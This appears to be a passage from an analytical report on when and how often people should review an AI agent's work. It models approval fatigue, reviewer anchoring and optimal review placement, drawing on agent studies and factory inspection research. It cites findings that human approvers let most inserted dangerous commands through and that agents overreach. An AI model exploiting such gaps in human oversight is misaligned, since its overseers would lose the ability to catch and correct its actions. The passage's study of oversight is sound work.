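These results come from one simulated shop with small models as the agents. All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, and most of the successful ones came from a stronger agent, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent instead of the mistake. Canale and Soulis found no sign of this, since false alarms were no more common on the weaker agents' successful runs than on the stronger agent's. A larger difference from the refund case is that the shop's files contained the facts needed for each task, whereas nobody wrote down the promise to the March customers.

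### Approval fatigue

Runs in that experiment averaged 17 points at which the supervisor could step in. A person who had to approve that many actions would probably check the later ones less carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This fatigue matters because people are often the main safeguard. Wang and colleagues, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

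An experiment and a set of interviews from 2025 provide some evidence of the burden. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who took part in planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed that summer had found shortcuts for reviewing code, such as treating passed tests as proof that it was correct.

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands,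 regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest kind of error for an automated check to catch, unlike a definition that leaves out 700 customers.

Other data from Anthropic are more favourable to early review. Users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests for permission. They evidently read many of the plans and know what they want, unlike the Prolific participants, who weren't working on their own projects. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were wrong, or how many wrong plans users accepted.

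If the billing manager detected 17 percent of errors when fresh and 5 percent after 50 approvals, her $200 review of the definition would be worth $340 in the first case and $100 in the second. Her fatigue is a reason to review early only if the company also asks her to approve many later steps. If it asks for just one approval, she can be just as fresh at step 5.

Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup program looks routine whatever the program contains.

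Fatigue also makes a record of approvals misleading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A company may want to give its agent more autonomy once the agent has a good record. If its reviewer catches half of the agent's mistakes, the company needs 299 approvals without an objection to be confident that the agent meets the 2 percent threshold, but it needs about 3,000 if the reviewer catches only 5 percent.

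Reviewers may get worse at spotting errors as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues apply the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that people get less practice at a job as machines take over more of it, and so are less prepared to step in when needed. They recommend training in the signs of fatigue, rotating reviewers, and deliberately slowing people down at important points, but their position paper doesn't test these remedies. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the value of a review will fall faster than the error rate.

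### Stating the goal instead of finding the error

Supporters of early review can reply that the manager only has to say what she wants, not find a mistake in the agent's definition. If she mentions the March promise before the agent starts, she prevents the error. She also avoids anchoring on the agent's answer, and the agent gets the information when it is most useful.

This is a good reply for anything she already has in mind, but people often discover what they want only after seeing some results. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants changed their goals partway through, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this differently, such as by using the average price, the highest or only the weekend price. They couldn't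 have given that instruction before learning that the price varied. Similarly, the manager may sincerely ask for refunds for "everyone the fault affected" without having considered customers who had two plans in one month.

An experiment on permissions also suggests that people have trouble writing instructions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules beforehand with people who approved actions one at a time. The rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the individual approvals did (95 percent interval 10 to 40), where overreach means actions beyond what the agent should have done. This figure comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules, but the result for the full sample was similar. Approving actions one at a time was also unreliable, since people approved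 40 percent of the overreach they saw. The experiment is only indirect evidence against the reply, because it tested rules about what an agent may do rather than statements of its purpose.

The agent can help the manager state her goal by asking about specific cases, such as the 700 customers it would find by checking the records first. She could then answer a question instead of looking for what was left out. Participants in the Magentic-UI study liked such questions and wanted more of them, especially if the agent collected them into one interruption.

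Suppose the agent asks about the right group in 60 percent of the runs where its definition would otherwise be wrong, and the manager answers correctly 90 percent of the time. Her answers would prevent 54 percent of wrong definitions, even if she never found a mistake by reading. With the earlier figures, that would make her time at step 1 worth about $1,080. The other 46 percent would include errors about groups the agent never asked about, which she would have to find later by checking the batch against evidence from outside the run.

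## Where a limited number of reviews does most good

The billing manager could answer the agent's questions at step 1 and check the payments at step 5, but a company with many such runs may have time for only one review per run. The best place for that review depends on whether the company cares more about avoiding rework or avoiding harm to customers.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct and redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, present a model that places reviews to save time. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people dealt with errors in the same way, which became the basis of the model:

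1. **Confirm.** The user looks at the latest result and decides whether it is what she wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it isn't, she goes back to the last step she confirmed and checks each later step until she finds the first wrong one.
3. **Correct.** She tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the wrong step and everything after it.

Frequent reviews leave fewer steps to search and redo, but the user spends more time confirming.

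Suppose she has confirmed everything up to step i, and her next review comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task from there is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m between the two reviews. V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j if all later reviews are in the best places. In the model, only the steps before m count as confirmed after a repair, so the redone steps can fail again.

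Since each value depends on later ones, the algorithm starts at the end, where there is always a review, and works back. In one of the researchers' examples, the last two of five steps each succeed 85 percent of the time, and it takes one unit of time to confirm a result, diagnose a step or redo a step. The time for corrections drops out, because the user has to correct every error wherever the reviews are. Once she has confirmed step 4, only the final review remains. It takes one unit, and 15 percent of the time she needs two more units and is back where she started:

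V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × [2 + V(4)], so V(4) = 1.53.

From step 3, the algorithm compares two plans. Reviewing after step 4 and again at the end takes 3.06 units on average, and reviewing only at the end takes 2.39. The algorithm therefore skips the review after step 4 and uses 2.39 as V(3) when it moves back to step 2.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single review at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task both ways.

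Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's schedule instead of 265, a saving of 13.54 percent. The saving was 17 percent for shopping, 16 percent for the game and 7 percent for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the schedule with intermediate reviews, and seven preferred a single review at the end.

Intermediate reviews cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. This supports the early view's claim about rework.

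The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers put an error into every run in the main comparison, but at the success rates they assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra reviews would only add time to those. Participants also spent 78 percent of the measured time waiting while the agent worked. Someone who can do other work during that time loses less when the agent has to redo something, so she should review less often.

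The reviews were also easier than many real ones, because each step was clearly right or wrong. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those trials, they saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

### Unequal steps and longer chains

In the user study, all the steps in a given kind of task had the same chance of error, so Zhou and colleagues used simulations to examine unequal chances. They simulated a 16-step task in which four steps near the middle succeeded 75 percent of the time, the steps before them 90 percent, and the steps after them 95 percent. The model placed more reviews among the four error-prone steps. When later results took longer to confirm, the model spaced the later reviews further apart.

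They also varied the success rate of all 16 steps together. At 70 percent or below, the model recommended a review after nearly every step. Above 80 percent, the number of reviews fell quickly, and at 99 percent only the final one remained.

Finally, they compared the model's schedule with reviews at random steps. The best random policy used the same number of reviews and took only slightly longer. This suggests that for tasks with similar steps, choosing a sensible number of reviews matters more than choosing exactly where to put them.

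A rough formula shows how that number depends on the error rate. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and let a review cost as much as c steps of work. If the reviews are k steps apart, an error wastes about half of that stretch on average, so reviews and rework together cost about

c/k + εk/2

per step. This is lowest when k = √(2c/ε). If a review costs as much as two steps and 1 percent of steps go wrong, the reviews should be about 20 steps apart. If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, they should be about 40 steps apart, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors still needs half as many reviews.

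Engineers have long used a square-root rule of this kind to decide how often to save the state of a long computation. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version for agents that return to the last checkpoint when a check fails. In experiments with GPT-6 Astra, they correctly predicted the best interval at every price of checking they tried. A program did the checking, so the result doesn't cover human reviewers who are tired or anchored.

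### Inspections on a production line

Factory managers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) reviews some fifty years of research on how many inspection stations a production line needs, and where to put them if the number is fixed. On a short line, a planner can try every arrangement. But each extra workstation doubles the number of arrangements, and a line of 18 has more than 260,000. Shetwan and colleagues found this method of limited use on lines longer than that.

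Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) solved the problem with dynamic programming, the method that Zhou and colleagues use. White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) treated it as a search for the shortest route, and covered both factories with limited inspection effort and those that could inspect at every stage.

Like Deming's rule, the traditional models usually recommend inspecting either every item at a stage or none. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) criticizes these models for ignoring the extra load that inspection and repair put on the production system. An agent's reviewers can become a bottleneck in the same way.

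Practical advice has often been simpler. Richter and McClellan (2015), in *Process Approach to Determining Quality Inspection Deployment*, trace one rule to American military documents from around 1960, which suggested inspecting as early as possible, before defects became extremely costly to correct. Tang and Tang (1996), in *When to Inspect!*, advise inspecting after steps that are likely to go wrong and before steps that are expensive, could jam the machinery, would hide a defect or would make rework costly.

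In the refund run, these rules suggest reviews at three different points, so a company with only one review still has to choose among them. The first is after step 1, because the definition is likely to be wrong and the tidy list from the record search hides the mistake. The second is before step 4, because drafting the notices takes the most staff time. The third is before step 5, because payment is hard to reverse.

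Such rules may also work for reasons other than the ones people give, or not work at all. *Location of Quality Inspection Stations* (Peters and Williams, 1984) tested five of them experimentally and found that, for several, the condition that was supposed to make the rule useful was not associated with how well it performed.

A case from Hewlett-Packard is closer to the refund run, because the best test came last. *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) describes a factory that tested each component on a circuit board, then the working board, then the finished product. Later tests found subtler defects, but the cause was harder to trace. A defect that reached a customer cost at least ten times the factory's other costs for a defect, mainly because of the repair visit and the lost goodwill.

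Chevalier and Wein collected large amounts of data but couldn't estimate the model's inputs well enough to find the best policy. They settled for a simpler one, which did much better than the factory's old policy in their limited calculations. A billing company will have less data, so it should look for a placement of reviews that works over a wide range of error rates.

### One review in a chain of five: wasted work

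Suppose an agent works through a chain of five steps. Each step independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong step spoils everything after it. The company can pay for one review during the run, and a final check is free. Both always find the first wrong step, and the agent then correctly redoes the work from there.

A step has to be redone if it, or any earlier step since the last review, was wrong. Without a review, the chance of redoing a step is 10 percent for step 1, 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent for step 2, 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent for step 3, and so on. The sum of these chances is the expected number of steps redone. A review resets the chance to 10 percent for the next step, after which it rises again in the same way.

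| Review | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Expected steps redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 41.0% | 1.31 |
| After step 1 | 10% | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 1.00 |
| After step 2 | 10% | 19% | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 0.85 |
| After step 3 | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 10% | 19% | 0.85 |
| After step 4 | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 10% | 1.00 |

The middle of the chain is the best place for a review because it leaves no long stretch in which an error can spread. In a five-step chain, a review after step 1 can catch only the errors made in that step, though it protects the four steps that follow. A review after step 4 can find errors in all four earlier steps, but by then most of the work they spoil is already done.

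Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a similar result for the related problem of learning which stage of a long process causes its failures. The evidence about an early stage weakens as later stages are added. If it weakens equally at every stage, evenly spaced checkpoints are best for the stage that is hardest to judge. Otherwise, the checkpoints should be closest together where the evidence weakens fastest.

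The early view does better if step 1 is the weak point. Suppose step 1 is wrong 30 percent of the time and the other steps still 10 percent. With a review after step 1, the expected number of steps redone is

0.30 + 0.10 + 0.19 + 0.271 + 0.344 = 1.20.

With a review after step 2, the chance of redoing step 2 is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37 percent, and the total is

0.30 + 0.37 + 0.10 + 0.19 + 0.271 = 1.23.

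The review after step 1 is now slightly better. The two places tie when step 1 is wrong about 27 percent of the time, so on these grounds the first step has to be nearly three times as error-prone as the others to justify putting the only review after it.

The time each step takes to redo can matter more. In the earlier estimate for the refund run, redoing the first four steps takes 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 30 minutes and 4 hours of staff time. If each step is wrong 10 percent of the time and the company always checks the finished batch, the expected rework is 96 minutes. Adding one review reduces that to 74 minutes if it comes after step 1, 54 after step 2 and 37 after step 3. The company should therefore check the list and the amounts after step 3, just before the manager and the agent start editing the notices, in line with Tang and Tang's rule about expensive steps.

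### The same chain with an irreversible last step

A free check at the end doesn't help if the agent has already paid the wrong people at step 5. The company then cares how often faulty work reaches that step. Suppose again that each step is wrong 10 percent of the time and repairs still succeed, but the review now catches only 90 percent of the runs that are faulty when it takes place.

Without a review, faulty work reaches step 5 in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4 percent of runs. A review after step 1 reduces the chance of a wrong definition from 10 to 1 percent, but leaves the next three steps unchecked:

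1 − 0.99 × 0.9³ = 27.8 percent.

A review just before step 5 can catch errors from all four steps, and misses a tenth of the faulty runs:

0.344 × 0.10 = 3.4 percent.

| Review | Runs in which faulty work reaches step 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| After step 1 | 27.8% |
| After step 2 | 20.5% |
| After step 3 | 12.4% |
| After step 4, just before step 5 | 3.4% |

Reviews after step 1 and step 4 tied on wasted work, but they differ greatly in how much harm they prevent. If every faulty payment run did $20,000 of harm, moving the review from after step 1 to just before step 5 would save about $4,900 per run on average. Differences in rework would rarely be large enough to outweigh that.

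### When the late reviewer is anchored

The comparison changes if the late reviewer is good at finding recent errors but not wrong definitions. Suppose the definition in step 1 is wrong 30 percent of the time and steps 2 to 4 are each wrong 2 percent of the time, as might happen with an agent that calculates well but often misunderstands the request. An early reviewer catches 90 percent of wrong definitions. A late reviewer catches 90 percent of the faulty runs in which the definition is right, but only a share x of the wrong definitions, because she has read a batch of work that agrees with them.

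With the early review, 3 percent of definitions are still wrong, and faulty work reaches step 5 in

1 − 0.97 × 0.98³ = 8.7 percent of runs.

With the late review, the figure is

0.30 × (1 − x) + 0.70 × (1 − 0.98³) × 0.10.

The second part is only 0.4 percent, so nearly all the remaining harm comes from wrong definitions. The two reviews are equally good when x is about 72 percent. If the late reviewer catches a smaller share of wrong definitions than that, the company should review early.

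If steps 2 to 4 are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 9 percent. The early reviewer now misses so many later errors that even a badly anchored late reviewer does better.

These figures assume an early reviewer who catches 90 percent of wrong definitions, far more than people caught in the experiments on flawed plans and wrong answers. If she catches only half, the late reviewer doesn't have to do as well either:

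| Chance of error at each of steps 2–4 | Wrong definitions caught early | Wrong definitions a late review must catch to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 72% |
| 2% | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% |

In the earlier example of anchoring, the manager notices half of the wrong definitions when she considers the question afresh and a fifth after reading the batch. If the error rate at the later steps is 2 percent, early review is better, letting faulty work through in 20 percent of runs compared with 24 percent for late review. If the error rate is 10 percent, late review is better, at 26 percent compared with 38 percent for early review. The best point for her to review therefore depends on how reliable the agent is after step 1, even when her bias stays the same.

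Factory research also finds that inspectors' errors can change the best places to inspect. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) allowed for inspectors who make mistakes. Ballou and Pazer's *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) found that, under certain conditions, a constant error rate significantly affected both the number and the placement of inspections, while variation in an inspector's performance made little difference. For the billing company, this suggests estimating the manager's average detection rate before considering how much it varies from day to day.

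Choosing a different reviewer may help as much as moving the review. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. The ranges below are the average gains, in percentage points, from different designs on two sets of programming tasks.

| When and how the check happens | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
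|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start tell the agent to check its work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The agent has to recheck its work when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate AI critic reviews the work before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The last two kinds of check both happen at the end, so the critic's larger gains probably depend more on who checks than on when. The experiment didn't test a separate critic at the start, so it can't show whether early or late review works better. It gives only weak evidence of anchoring. A critic guided by the task alone produced a gain 1.0 to 1.5 points larger than one also guided by the agent's claims in three of four comparisons, but 2.2 points smaller in the fourth.

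If the company has time for two reviews, it may not have to choose between an early one and a late one. In the chain with error rates of 30 percent at step 1 and 2 percent at each of steps 2 to 4, suppose a manager catches half of the wrong definitions early and a fifth of the remaining ones late. With both reviews, faulty work reaches step 5 in 12.5 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for the early review alone and 24 percent for the late one. Even if the late review caught no wrong definitions, the figure for both would be only 15.5 percent, because the late review would still catch most of the errors from steps 2 to 4.

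### What independence and perfect repair leave out

The five-step calculations assume that errors at different steps are independent. In real runs, errors may cluster, and how this changes the best place for a review depends on why they cluster.

Early review becomes more useful relative to late review when one error causes the next. In the extreme case, steps 2 to 4 go wrong only when step 1 has gone wrong. Without a review, faulty work then reaches step 5 in 10 percent of runs. A review that catches 90 percent of errors reduces this to 1 percent, whether it comes after step 1 or just before step 5. The late review therefore no longer prevents more harm than the early one, and the early one also avoids wasted work on steps 2 to 4.

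Errors can also cluster because some tasks are hard throughout. A company's billing records may be so confusing that the agent is likely to misread them at every step. In that case, correcting the definition doesn't make the next three steps safer, so the late review keeps much of its advantage. Finding an error at step 1 still gives the company a reason to add a review later in the same run.

The assumption that redone steps are always right is more doubtful. Suppose redone steps fail 10 percent of the time, as the original ones do, and the reviewer keeps checking until the work is right. A review in the middle of the chain is still best. In the calculation of wasted work, the expected number of steps redone rises from 1.31 to 1.67 without a review, from 1.00 to 1.22 with a review after step 1 or 4, and from 0.85 to 1.00 with one after step 2 or 3.

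The harm figures change more if nobody checks the repairs. A late review finds many faulty runs, and the agent may have to redo up to four steps in each, possibly making a new error at every step. Faulty work then reaches step 5 in 10.8 percent of runs instead of 3.4 percent. For the review after step 1, the figure rises only from 27.8 to 28.5 percent, because the agent has just one step to redo. Late review still prevents far more harm, but in about two thirds of the remaining faulty runs, the reviewer caught the fault and the agent failed to repair it.

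Some factory models, such as the one in *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems*, include errors in repair as well as in production and inspection. For the refunds, a simple precaution is to hold the payments until the manager has checked the corrected batch. This requires a second review only in the runs where she finds a mistake.
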